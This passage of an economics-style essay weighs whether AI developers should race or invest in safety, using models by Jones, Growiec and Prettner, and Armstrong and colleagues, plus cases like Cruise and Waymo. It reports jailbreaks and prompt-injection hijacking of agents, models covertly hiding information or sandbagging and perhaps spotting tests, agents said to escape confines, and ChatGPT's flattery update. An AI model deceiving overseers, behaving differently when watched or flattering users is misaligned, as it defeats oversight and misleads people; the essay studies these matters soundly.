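Whether a low estimate of the danger supports racing depends on the reason for it. If LeCun is right about language models, nobody will get superintelligence or a decisive advantage from them, so there is less to gain from winning as well as less danger. Racing at full speed makes more sense for someone who expects AI to be enormously powerful and also easy to control. Some forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute panel doubted that a disaster would kill 10% of humanity because they expected smaller disasters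 to bring in protective rules first. A developer can't consistently rely on that reasoning while planning to keep racing after smaller disasters.

### What a selfish society should pay

Jones asks what people should spend to reduce the risk if they care only about their own lives. In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety. After some years there is a single moment of danger, and everyone who survives it goes on to live out their life. The best share of income to spend on safety, s, satisfies

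s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here δ is the chance of extinction, V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends 1% more on safety. With cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 2% of their income on safety.

Jones then lets the effect of spending vary with the amount. In his main case, the danger comes after ten years and the chance of extinction without safety spending is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. After discounting, and allowing for the ten years that have passed, the life still ahead is worth about 120 years of consumption. Removing a 0.5% chance of losing it is therefore worth about 0.6 of a year's income. Jones finds that people should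 spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

That is a lot of money for a modest reduction in risk, and the best amount to spend depends on the inputs. Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values, drawing the initial risk from between 0% and 2%. On average the best spending was 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the runs, when the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. If the initial risk is only 0.1%, with everything else as in the main case, people should spend nothing. So if those who hold the low-estimate view are right about the risk, Jones's model supports their view of what to do.

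In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones says that the right amount to spend on safety is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". But his model treats society as a single decision-maker with no rival. One person's spending also protects everyone else, so any individual or small country would be better off if others paid. The chief executive of a leading developer is unusual because she can pay for safety work with shareholders' money, and that work might noticeably improve her own chance of survival.

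Jones describes the race between companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each thinks it might be safer than the others and so had better take part. Taking part is also the better choice under the break-even formula at the 1% risk in his main case, though only just for the state with the modest prize, and it would not be at a 15% risk.

### When danger makes people impatient

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that fear of extinction can lead people to invest less in preventing it. A greater risk of extinction makes people less likely to be alive in thirty years, so they have less reason to save for then.

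In their model, m is a person's chance of dying in any year from ordinary causes and M is the chance that humanity dies out that year. A selfish person multiplies the value of anything one year away by (1 − M)(1 − m), and the value of anything thirty years away by that number to the power of thirty. Leaving ordinary deaths aside, an extinction risk of 1% a year reduces the value of a benefit thirty years away to 74%, and a risk of 5% a year reduces it to 21%. Safety research that takes a long time to produce benefits then looks like a poor use of resources.

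This seems to contradict Jones, in whose model spending rises from 8.3% of GDP to 23.2% as the initial risk rises from 0.5% to 2%. But in Jones's model, spending reduces the risk, whereas Growiec and Prettner's basic calculation takes the risk as given. They make an exception for people who believe that a particular measure would work, since those people would expect to live longer. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec describes another paper he wrote with Prettner, in which a self-interested person would spend massively on preventing extinction and would sometimes prefer that nobody developed transformative AI.

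A developer has good reason to invest in safety work if it thinks its own work can prevent a catastrophe. But if it thinks a rival will cause one no matter what it does, it has reason to take its profits early, and telling it that the danger is greater than it thought may only make it hurry.

### Racing against old age

A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that, for an individual, getting superintelligence soon might make the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever, which the selfish calculation leaves out. A 60-year-old executive might expect to live another 30 years and hope that AI would add 270. If every year counts equally, the gain is nine times the loss, and the break-even probability rises to 90%, the same as for the firm that counts only profits.

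Economists have found something similar with more careful assumptions. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) supposes that AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. If each doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing, they should accept a 33% risk. If extra consumption loses its value faster, as it plausibly does for people who already live well, they should accept 2% or less. But if AI would also halve death rates, even these more cautious people should accept about 25%, because a selfish person cares only about their total risk of dying, whether from cancer or AI.

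So anyone who expects AI to defeat ageing can rationally prefer building it to never having it, even at a risk well above the 10% or 15% in most of the estimates. The post's author doubts that many government officials think this way but concedes that the heads of AI companies may.

The argument is much weaker as a reason to beat a rival. If a rival's AI cures ageing, the executive can probably buy the treatment. Most of the benefit comes from somebody building safe AI, so it isn't part of the winner's advantage. The executive should therefore care more about whether the first superintelligence is safe than about who owns it.

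Slowing down, unlike giving up, only delays AI. Someone with a 1% chance of dying in the next year loses about a 1% chance of a very long life if AI arrives a year later. If the extra year reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than about one percentage point, waiting improves that person's own odds of a very long life. The old and the ill are more likely to die while waiting, so they should want to go faster than the young.

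People who care about their children should be more cautious too. In Growiec and Prettner's model, ordinary mortality doesn't make people impatient if they value their descendants' lives as much as their own and the population stays constant, because their children will be there to enjoy what they miss. Extinction would kill the children as well, so for such people dying in an AI catastrophe is worse than dying of cancer.

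### The most optimistic developer sets the pace

Suppose five developers have paused. All of them think a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, so each would break the pause if it put the risk of catastrophe below 10%. The true risk is 15%. Their separate estimates are 8%, 12%, 15%, 18% and 22%. The average is correct, and four of the five would hold back, but the developer that estimates 8% builds anyway.

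When any one of several parties can act alone, the one that does tends to be the one that has most underestimated the harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse. It can occur even if none of the parties is reckless or biased, and it gets worse as more developers join.

The AI Impacts survey suggests how large the effect could be. About 49% of its respondents put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment below 10%. If two developers held the views of two respondents picked at random, the chance that at least one of them gave an estimate below 10% would be 74%. With five developers, it would be about 97%. Real developers talk to each other and read the same research, so their estimates should differ less than those of randomly picked respondents. But people who think the work is too dangerous may leave, as Coxon did, which would make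 those who stay more optimistic than the field as a whole.

A selfish developer has a reason to correct for the curse, because it will die too if its estimate is too low. If it alone wants to go ahead, and the others have seen the same evidence, it should suspect that it has made a mistake. In the example, the developer that said 8% would hold back if it adopted the group's average of 15%. It might reasonably keep its own estimate if it knew something the others didn't, such as a safety method it had kept secret. To adopt the average, it would also have to believe what the others told it, and a developer that wants its rivals to stay paused has a reason to exaggerate the danger.

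## Is safety spending a waste? What it costs and what it returns

A developer might put the chance of catastrophe at 15% and still spend very little on safety, because it thinks the work achieves nothing or costs too much ground. Critics of safety spending say that it only slows a firm down and wastes its resources. The strongest form of their case has three premises:

- The risk of catastrophe is negligible.
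- Safety work does not reduce the risk.
- Safety work costs a developer so much speed that it loses the race.

### Who holds which premise

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is probably the best-known defender of the claim that the risk is negligible. In a June 2023 essay on the firm's website, he wrote that "AI will not destroy the world" and described it as a computer program that people own and control like any other technology. That October, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), he listed "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names for a six-decade campaign to demoralise society. He promised to explain to people caught up in it that their fears are unwarranted.

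Andreessen also objects to delay, saying that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". Those deaths would be among patients and accident victims, so most of the harm would fall on the public, not on the developer that slows down. Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value. By that figure, a developer that delays a useful product loses about a fiftieth of what society loses. His argument therefore gives a regulator more reason to avoid delay than it gives a selfish firm. Andreessen doesn't discuss in the manifesto whether safety work succeeds.

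An essay published by the think tank CIRSD quotes the economist Tyler Cowen asking what would have happened if everyone had stopped developing social media for six months in 2006 to think about its possible harms. He doubted that the delay would have taught anyone much, because the harms were hardly obvious then and people still argue about them. This is a good objection to pausing to reflect, but it has less force against a developer that spends the six months attacking its own finished system to see how it fails.

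Cowen has also argued that anyone who fears extinction should bet against the stock market, and in September 2026 he challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use. Matthew Yglesias replied in his newsletter, Slow Boring, that optimists call everyone with safety concerns a "doomer" and then wonder why the doomers don't act as if the world were doomed. He admitted it was a little embarrassing for the worried side that its view was so hard to tell apart from optimism. But someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe also sees a 90% chance of avoiding one, quite possibly with an economic boom, and can sensibly own shares.

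Fudenberg and Koh cite three sources for the claim that a rival will press ahead if a firm slows: Andreessen, a September 2026 column by Cowen called *A doomsday scenario for American AI*, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner thinks speed matters, but he wanted a large American lead partly so that the United States could use some of it for safety.

Other critics focus on motives. In *The death of humanity*, a commentary for Fortune, Messer (2026) says that the disaster isn't coming and that everyone promoting the story has something to sell. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, the writer Cory Doctorow, posting as mostlysignssomeportents (2026), doubts that current methods will ever produce intelligence. He calls worrying about intelligent AI a distraction at best and a cynical marketing ploy at worst. In *Roundup #88*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026)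 lists five groups that oppose a slowdown, starting with the Trump administration, which fears a slowdown would hurt economic growth, and then investors.

The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) cites the AI industry's record to dispute its warnings. In 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director, the company withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared fake news, impersonation and spam. GPT-2 now looks primitive, and it caused no catastrophe. That is a reason to discount developers' warnings somewhat, though OpenAI was worried then about harms like spam, not extinction. The column also accepts that AI poses real risks and says Americans should demand safer systems, but it objects to governments deciding how fast developers may work.

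The full case against safety spending is therefore a composite, and most of these critics would probably reject part of it.

### What has to be true for the money to be wasted

The critics don't need all three premises. Safety work can't prevent a catastrophe if there is no danger or if the work is useless. Either claim makes the spending a waste, provided the work takes time or money and brings no other benefit. The claim about speed isn't enough on its own, because work that slows a developer down can still be worth doing.

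Someone who believes that safety work is useless may still want to slow down. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate. Because he also thinks the danger is great, he sees this as a reason to go slower. The belief that safety work is useless is a reason to race only for someone who thinks the danger is small or is sure that a rival will build anyway.

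Moderate versions of the premises can also combine. Suppose that losing is as bad as winning is good, that a catastrophe is nine times as bad as losing, and that a developer has an even chance of beating a rival that won't slow down. The winner's chance of losing control of its AI is the same whichever developer wins. A safety programme would reduce that chance by a fifth for the developer's AI but wouldn't change it for the rival's.

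If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the developer expects to lose 0.9W without the programme, where W is the gain from winning, and 0.8W with it, if the programme doesn't slow the developer down. Each percentage point that the programme takes off the developer's chance of winning adds 0.02W to the expected loss. The developer should therefore go ahead if the programme lowers its chance of winning by less than five percentage points.

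| Chance of catastrophe | With the safety programme | Largest acceptable drop in the chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5 percentage points |
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.5 points |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.05 points |

At a 1% risk, a programme half as effective would justify giving up only a quarter of a percentage point. So a critic can reasonably call the spending a waste if they think the risk is small, the safety work is weak and the race is close, even without thinking any of the numbers is zero. For someone who accepts a risk of 10% or more, whether the spending is a waste depends on how much safety work slows development and how much it achieves.

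### How much does it slow a developer down?

Nobody can measure directly how a safety programme changes a developer's chance of winning, but several of its ingredients have a price.

Computing power is the easiest to convert into time. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models grows four to five times a year. If it grows fourfold, a developer that sets aside a share s of its computing power reaches any given scale later by

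ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln 4 years.

Setting aside 2% of its computing power for safety delays a developer by about five days, 20% by about two months, and a third by about three and a half months. The delay doesn't grow as long as the developer's computing power keeps growing at the same rate. But the formula covers only computing power, so a developer that also moves its best researchers to safety work may be delayed by more than this.

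Companies seem to spend smaller shares than these. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on how to control superintelligence. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to that amount. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune that year that the number of OpenAI staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16, at a company with more than a thousand employees. That is one person's count, and it leaves out people who work on the safety of current products. Companies rarely publish such figures, so it is hard to check what they say about their safety work or its cost.

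Safety training can also make a model less capable. In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained open reasoning models on examples of how to handle harmful requests. When the examples were curt refusals, accuracy on reasoning tests fell by about 31%. When the examples worked through the request before answering, accuracy fell by only about 7%, but the model gave many more harmful answers than it did after training on refusals. These university researchers added safety training at the end, with little data. A large company can lose less accuracy by mixing safety examples with ordinary training, so the 31% is better read as the loss from a crude method.

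Safety filters also take computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reported on separate models that read what users type and what the main model writes, and block help with things like chemical weapons. The filters added 23.7% to the computing power needed to answer users. In a sample of real traffic, the model refused an extra 0.38% of conversations, a difference small enough to be chance. An early version had refused far too many harmless questions to be usable. In January 2026 Anthropic described a redesign in which a light check reads everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to a second check that needs more computing power. It reported a fortyfold saving in computing power compared with running the second check on everything, and a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. Anthropic measured its own product in both cases and has reasons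 to make safety look cheap. Still, the cost of this safeguard seems to have fallen a great deal within a year.

Testing takes time. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. People who spoke to the Financial Times said that by April 2025, staff and outside testers were getting only days to examine some of OpenAI's new models. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

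| What the developer gives up | Size of the cost | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning accuracy after added safety training | About 31% with curt refusals, 7% with reasoned ones | University experiment on open models |
| Computing power for the 2025 filters | 23.7% more when answering users | Anthropic's own measurement |
| Harmless conversations refused because of the 2025 filters | Up to 0.38% | Anthropic's own measurement |
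| Refusals with the 2026 filters | 0.05% of traffic | Anthropic's own measurement |
| Testing before release | Six months for GPT-4, days for some models in 2025 | OpenAI, then the Financial Times's sources |
| Research computing power | 20% promised, far less delivered | OpenAI, then Fortune's sources |

Most of these costs fall on the product rather than the research. A filter makes each answer more expensive to produce, and a month of testing delays a month's sales. Neither has to delay the next model, which can already be in training. They slow a developer mainly by reducing its revenue, which leaves it less money for chips. The critics' case is stronger against measures that delay research itself, such as halting training, and the pauses of 2026 cost much more than anything in the table.

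Giving outside evaluators access may also be expensive. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised independent evaluators the same access as employees. According to thezvi, the companies have not given all the access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect and full access is costly and annoying.

Another way to check the claim about speed is to see whether careful companies are losing. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, the highest grade in its safety index, and gave xAI and Meta a D. Nine months later, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as the company currently winning the AI race. Anthropic had two consecutive profitable quarters, was preparing to go public and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf is a critic of Amodei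 and was trying to show that the company profits from the race it deplores.

Anthropic's success doesn't show that safety work has no competitive downside, because the company might be even further ahead if it were less careful. Amodei says it has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and thezvi, who follows the company closely, thinks it sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't. But it is hard to argue that safety spending makes a firm lose the race when one of the two highest-rated firms is in front.

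### Does the work make AI safer?

Safety measures can greatly reduce some kinds of failure. In Sharma and colleagues' test of 10,000 attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous help, 86% succeeded when the model was unprotected and 4.4% succeeded when it had filters. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version for a week in February 2025, and one person found a single method that worked on all eight forbidden questions.

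The UK government's AI Security Institute, which has less reason to flatter the companies, reported in December 2025 that its experts had needed about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's biological safeguards and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. The safeguards slow attackers down considerably but do not stop determined ones, and the institute said it had found such a method for every system it had tested.

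Those results concern people misusing AI, and the evidence on losing control of it is much weaker. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deceptive behaviour, trained two models to follow explicit rules against acting covertly, for example by hiding information or secretly doing a task badly. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests in the model o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the trained models' reasoning also more often included statements that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests. A more capable system could pass every such test and still behave differently in real use.

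Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI agents' hijacking of a public website as proof that current systems can escape their confines. OpenAI is among the companies that put the most effort into safety. Its failures show that this effort was not enough, but not that it was useless, since nobody knows what would have happened without it.

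Some critics say that much of what companies call safety research is really capability research. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) tested this across dozens of models. It combined each model's results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then checked how closely results on popular safety tests followed that score. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. A developer could therefore improve its TruthfulQA score by building a bigger model and announce this as progress on safety. Other safety tests barely followed capability, and on a test of dangerous knowledge, more capable models scored as less safe.

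Resistance to attack seems to be one kind of safety that developers have to work on deliberately, because greater capability alone doesn't provide it. In a public competition reported by Zou and colleagues (2025), people made 1.8 million attempts to hijack 22 AI agents with planted instructions, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Larger and more capable models were not much harder to hijack than weaker ones.

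The criticism that safety research is really capability research is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that safety work slows developers down. If the research improves capabilities, it makes products better and shouldn't slow a developer much, if at all. A critic can make the two complaints about different projects, but can't easily make both about the same one. People who fear the race have more reason to worry about the overlap, because money that a firm spends on "safety" may speed everyone up.

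Another objection is that safety spending is all publicity. Even thezvi, who values the companies' published risk reports because they often contain embarrassing admissions, thinks a developer could easily produce an empty one. He says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law on frontier AI and keeps another that it actually uses. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a post in his newsletter, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison between independent evaluators and bank regulators, because bank regulators can call on serious government penalties. These are good reasons to distrust announcements. A selfish developer that wants to survive has its own reason to distrust them, since a report that fools the public doesn't stop its AI from escaping.

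Safety work therefore does reduce the risk of misuse by ordinary attackers, but whether it reduces the risk of loss of control is unproven. The calculation above assumes that the programme cuts the risk by a fifth. That figure is a guess, and the real reduction could plausibly be much larger or close to zero.

### Returns that need no catastrophe

Safety work can also pay for itself in ordinary ways, which matters most to developers who think the risk of extinction is tiny.

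The clearest example is a better product. In 2022 OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model on people's judgements of which answers were more helpful, truthful and harmless. The largest resulting model, InstructGPT, needed less than 2% as much extra computing power as the original training had used. People asked to compare answers preferred those of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The method came largely from safety researchers, and OpenAI soon used it to build ChatGPT. A firm that had refused to fund the research as a waste would have missed one of the most profitable ideas in the industry. (It also did a great deal to start the present race, which some of those researchers may regret.)

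Customers may also prefer a model that is less safe. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. A few expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI went ahead because users in trials had liked the new version. It withdrew the update within days, after complaints. Customers objected only once the flattery had become ridiculous, and a somewhat subtler version might have stayed and sold well.

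Caution can help a company hire. Amodei says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have the same effect. thezvi likes this but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think it will help them fit in. If Amodei is right, the developer gains a recruit and also benefits when a rival copies the practice and becomes less dangerous.

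Lawsuits give firms another reason to be careful. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to continue suing Character.AI, whose chatbot her teenage son had talked to before he killed himself. The company later stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Amodei wants to keep this kind of liability, and says that obeying safety regulations should not excuse a firm that failed to take reasonable care. He doesn't think lawsuits are enough, and thezvi agrees, because the incentives are misaligned. Limited liability caps what a firm's owners can lose, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters.

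An insurer could charge careful developers less, but only if it covers AI in the first place. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies because they could not predict the losses. Insurers need records of many similar accidents to work out how much to discount for safety measures, and so far they have those for only a few uses of AI, such as driving.

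The largest developers may also profit from safety rules themselves. The Blaze observes that big firms can absorb the cost of compliance and influence common standards more easily than newcomers. Fudenberg and Koh note a similar warning, that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. The public has good reason to dislike this, but a selfish firm would count it as a return on caution.

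Andreessen's own account of markets suggests they should supply some safety. He writes that when buyers stay away, a seller either learns and changes or goes out of business. That works for safety if buyers can see that a product is dangerous and can buy a safer one elsewhere.

### Cruise and Waymo

Robotaxi companies have tested this more thoroughly than chatbot companies. In August 2023, California allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, was expanding fast and planned to enter many more cities. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had moved more slowly. It grew out of a project Google began in 2009, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, and did not take ordinary passengers on motorways until November 2025.

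On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her before stopping. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

A very careful human driver might also have hit her, and a person caused the first collision. Cruise did itself more harm over the next few days, when its staff showed regulators a video but did not tell them about the dragging. A poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing it in the video. A law firm that investigated for Cruise blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. On 24 October the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that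 the company had misrepresented information about their safety.

Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide and recalled 950 of them. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it dismissed nine other executives and about a quarter of its staff. It also paid comparatively small fines of $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency and $500,000 to settle a criminal case in which it admitted filing a false report. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

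Waymo kept its permits. It was giving about 10,000 paid rides a week in May 2023, about 150,000 by the time Cruise closed its service, and about 400,000 in February 2026, when investors valued it at $126 billion. Its caution also shows in its insurance claims. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared claims from 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers in the same areas, and found 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Waymo helped write the comparison, but Swiss Re has its own money at stake in getting such numbers right.

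This evidence suggests that Waymo, the slower firm, won because it was still allowed to operate. Uber's experience supports this: one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and the company sold its self-driving unit two years later. But the comparison between Waymo and Cruise has weaknesses even as evidence about self-driving cars. Waymo's owner, Alphabet, could afford to lose money for longer than Cruise's owner, General Motors, which said it was leaving the business partly because of the cost of expanding and the growing competition. Waymo had also started earlier and arguably had better technology, which may have made it easier to be cautious. And Cruise might have survived its accident if it had been open about it. Waymo has had recalls and collisions since then without losing its permits.

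The lesson from Cruise applies only partly to the race for AGI. Cruise needed a licence that the state could take away within weeks, and in most places no official can do that to an AI developer. Everyone could see what had happened to the woman under the car, but customers can't tell an AI model with a hidden dangerous flaw from a safe one. Robotaxis also have small failures often enough that companies, regulators and insurers can learn from them over millions of miles, while an AI developer may not get a smaller failure as a warning before the most serious one.

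The accident also left Waymo unharmed and free to take Cruise's passengers. A careful developer would gain no customers from a catastrophe that struck everyone, so it can profit from outlasting a reckless rival only if the rest of the industry survives the accident. Such accidents are more likely than extinction, so the commercial reward is real, but it isn't a reward for preventing extinction.

### Careless firms that kept their customers

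Several AI companies with poor safety records have done well. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI, Elon Musk's company, a D for safety in July 2025. That month, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts. Within a week, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for xAI and three other companies. In January 2026, while people were using Grok to make sexual images of real women without their consent, xAI raised $20 billion from investors. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a time, and regulators elsewhere opened investigations, but these consequences don't seem to have been serious enough to make the company regret its choices.

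The Chinese company DeepSeek received an F in the same index. Cisco researchers had tested its R1 model with 50 harmful requests that January, and it complied with all of them. DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in the American App Store at about that time. Some governments banned the app from official devices, mostly because they worried about where users' data would go.

These cases are evidence against the hope that customers will make safety profitable. Most people choose a chatbot because it is good or cheap, and a bad grade from a non-profit has little bearing on their own experience. Banks, hospitals and other firms that can be sued over a mistake have more reason to care about safety, which may partly explain why a careful company can do well selling to businesses. But these firms care more about leaks and wrong answers than about whether a future system might escape.

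Karpf is harsher, arguing that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned. He points out that Amodei isn't worried enough to delay selling shares in Anthropic. His argument is persuasive if self-interest means the company's profits, but less so if it means Amodei's own survival. Even then, Amodei can protect his survival only as far as his investors and rivals let him.

Homeland Security News Wire expects competitive pressure to prevail over safety, and compares it to the pressure on Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and the affair cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Airlines kept buying from Boeing, largely because Airbus, the only other supplier of such planes, had years of orders to fill. Companies that buy AI can often switch suppliers within days, so a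 developer whose product visibly fails them has more to fear than Boeing did. But customers can't switch in response to a flaw that neither they nor the developer has found.

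## How much caution to choose if the rival will not slow

In the last section's calculation, a developer could only accept or reject a safety programme as a whole. Real developers can choose how much safety work to do, and they may have to choose while a rival goes as fast as it can.

### Safety as a handicap

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this choice into a model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the model describes them with five quantities:

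- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ.
- μ is how much capability matters. If μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by being careless.
- s is the team's safety level, which it chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how bad it is for a team if a rival succeeds.

The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team's safety counts against it in the race. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

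Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. (Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth, since teams know their resources but not how hard AI is to build.) All the teams have chosen the same safety level, s, and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount, ε.

The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win replaces a rival's success with its own, and since the winner's AI works only with probability s, that is worth s × e. The total gain is therefore εse/μ. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in all those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

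s = μ / (en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. At that level no team wants to change its mind.

With μ at 1, two teams that hate each other (e = 1) choose 50% safety, so the race ends in disaster half the time. If they mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), they choose full safety. Five teams with e at 1 choose 20% safety. A team in a crowded race is unlikely to win, so it gives little weight to the danger of its own AI. Cutting safety still improves its chances as much as it would in a race between two teams.

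This leaves every team worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, describes it as a race to the bottom on safety and gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. By that formula, the two bitter enemies expect 0.25 each, but would expect 0.5 each if both chose full safety.

### A rival that takes no precautions

In that equilibrium, each team responds to the others. Armstrong and colleagues don't work out what a team should do if a rival takes no precautions and won't change, but the answer follows from their model's assumptions.

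With two teams and μ at 1, disaster is certain if the careless rival wins, so the other team gets something only if it wins and its AI works. Its expected payoff is s(1 − s)²/2, where s is its level of caution, and this is highest when s is one-third. The team then wins only 22% of the time, but copying the rival would be worse because every victory would end in disaster. Against a rival that takes some care, the team still does best by being more careful than the rival, unless the rival is already fairly careful.

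| Rival's safety level | Best response if e = 1 | Best response if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 33% |
| 20% | 40% | 47% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 100% | 82% | 100% |

This makes caution look better than it should, because hardly anyone thinks that a careless developer is certain to cause a disaster. Suppose that carelessness causes one with probability d, and that full safety removes the whole risk. Against a careless rival, a team's first small step towards safety is then worth taking if

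d / 2 > (1 − d) × e / μ.

The left side is the benefit of a safer AI in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The right side is the loss from winning less often. When d is high, this loss is smaller than before, because a careless rival's victory may be worth nothing.

The payoffs in earlier sections determine enmity, e. If losing is as bad as winning is good, and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as losing, then the gap between winning and losing is a fifth of the gap between winning and catastrophe, so e is 0.2. The table shows how dangerous carelessness must be before a selfish team should take any precautions against a careless rival.

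| Size of catastrophe compared with winning | Enmity | μ = 1 (safety is costly) | μ = 5 | μ = 10 (safety is cheap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 67% | 29% | 17% |
| 9 times as bad | 0.2 | 29% | 7% | 4% |
| 99 times as bad | 0.02 | 4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

A developer that sees a 15% risk of catastrophe, and thinks a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning is good, should take no precautions if μ is 1. If μ is 5, it should choose about 91% safety. Its chance of winning would then fall from 50% to 33%, and the chance that the race ends in catastrophe would fall from 15% to about 10%. So critics who say that safety work loses too much ground would be right if μ is 1 but badly wrong if it is 5. Developers have mostly reported small burdens from individual safeguards, which fits a higher μ better, but nobody has measured μ.

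This does not conflict with the earlier result that slowing down alone never benefits a developer facing a determined rival when there is a single shared risk, because here the developer loses ground in the race but gets a safer AI in return.

### How much of a lead a developer can spend

The calculation changes again if every team knows everyone's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses 40% safety, the second team can win only by dropping to just under 20%. Winning that way is worth about 0.2 to the second team. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2, because the leader's AI works 40% of the time and the second team values that success half as much as its own. The second team therefore gains nothing by cutting its safety far enough to win.

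If the leader chose 60% safety, the second team could win with just under 40%. Winning that way would be worth about 0.4 to the second team, compared with 0.3 for letting the leader win, so it would cut its safety. The highest safety level the leader can hold is therefore its lead divided by enmity, or full safety if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. A developer can be more careful when it has a long lead or a rival that wouldn't much mind losing.

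But the second team stops only because it knows that its own carelessness is dangerous. A team that thinks its AI will work regardless has no reason to stop. If it takes no precautions at all, the leader has to keep its own safety below its lead to win, which in the example means just under 20% instead of 40%. The leader can still use nearly all of its lead for safety, which is much better than using none of it.

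### Safety work that reaches the rival

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that loses has wasted its safety work. Real safety research doesn't disappear when its authors come second, and a rival may use it. (Fudenberg and Koh go to the other extreme, since in their model safety advances at the same rate for both firms whatever either does.)

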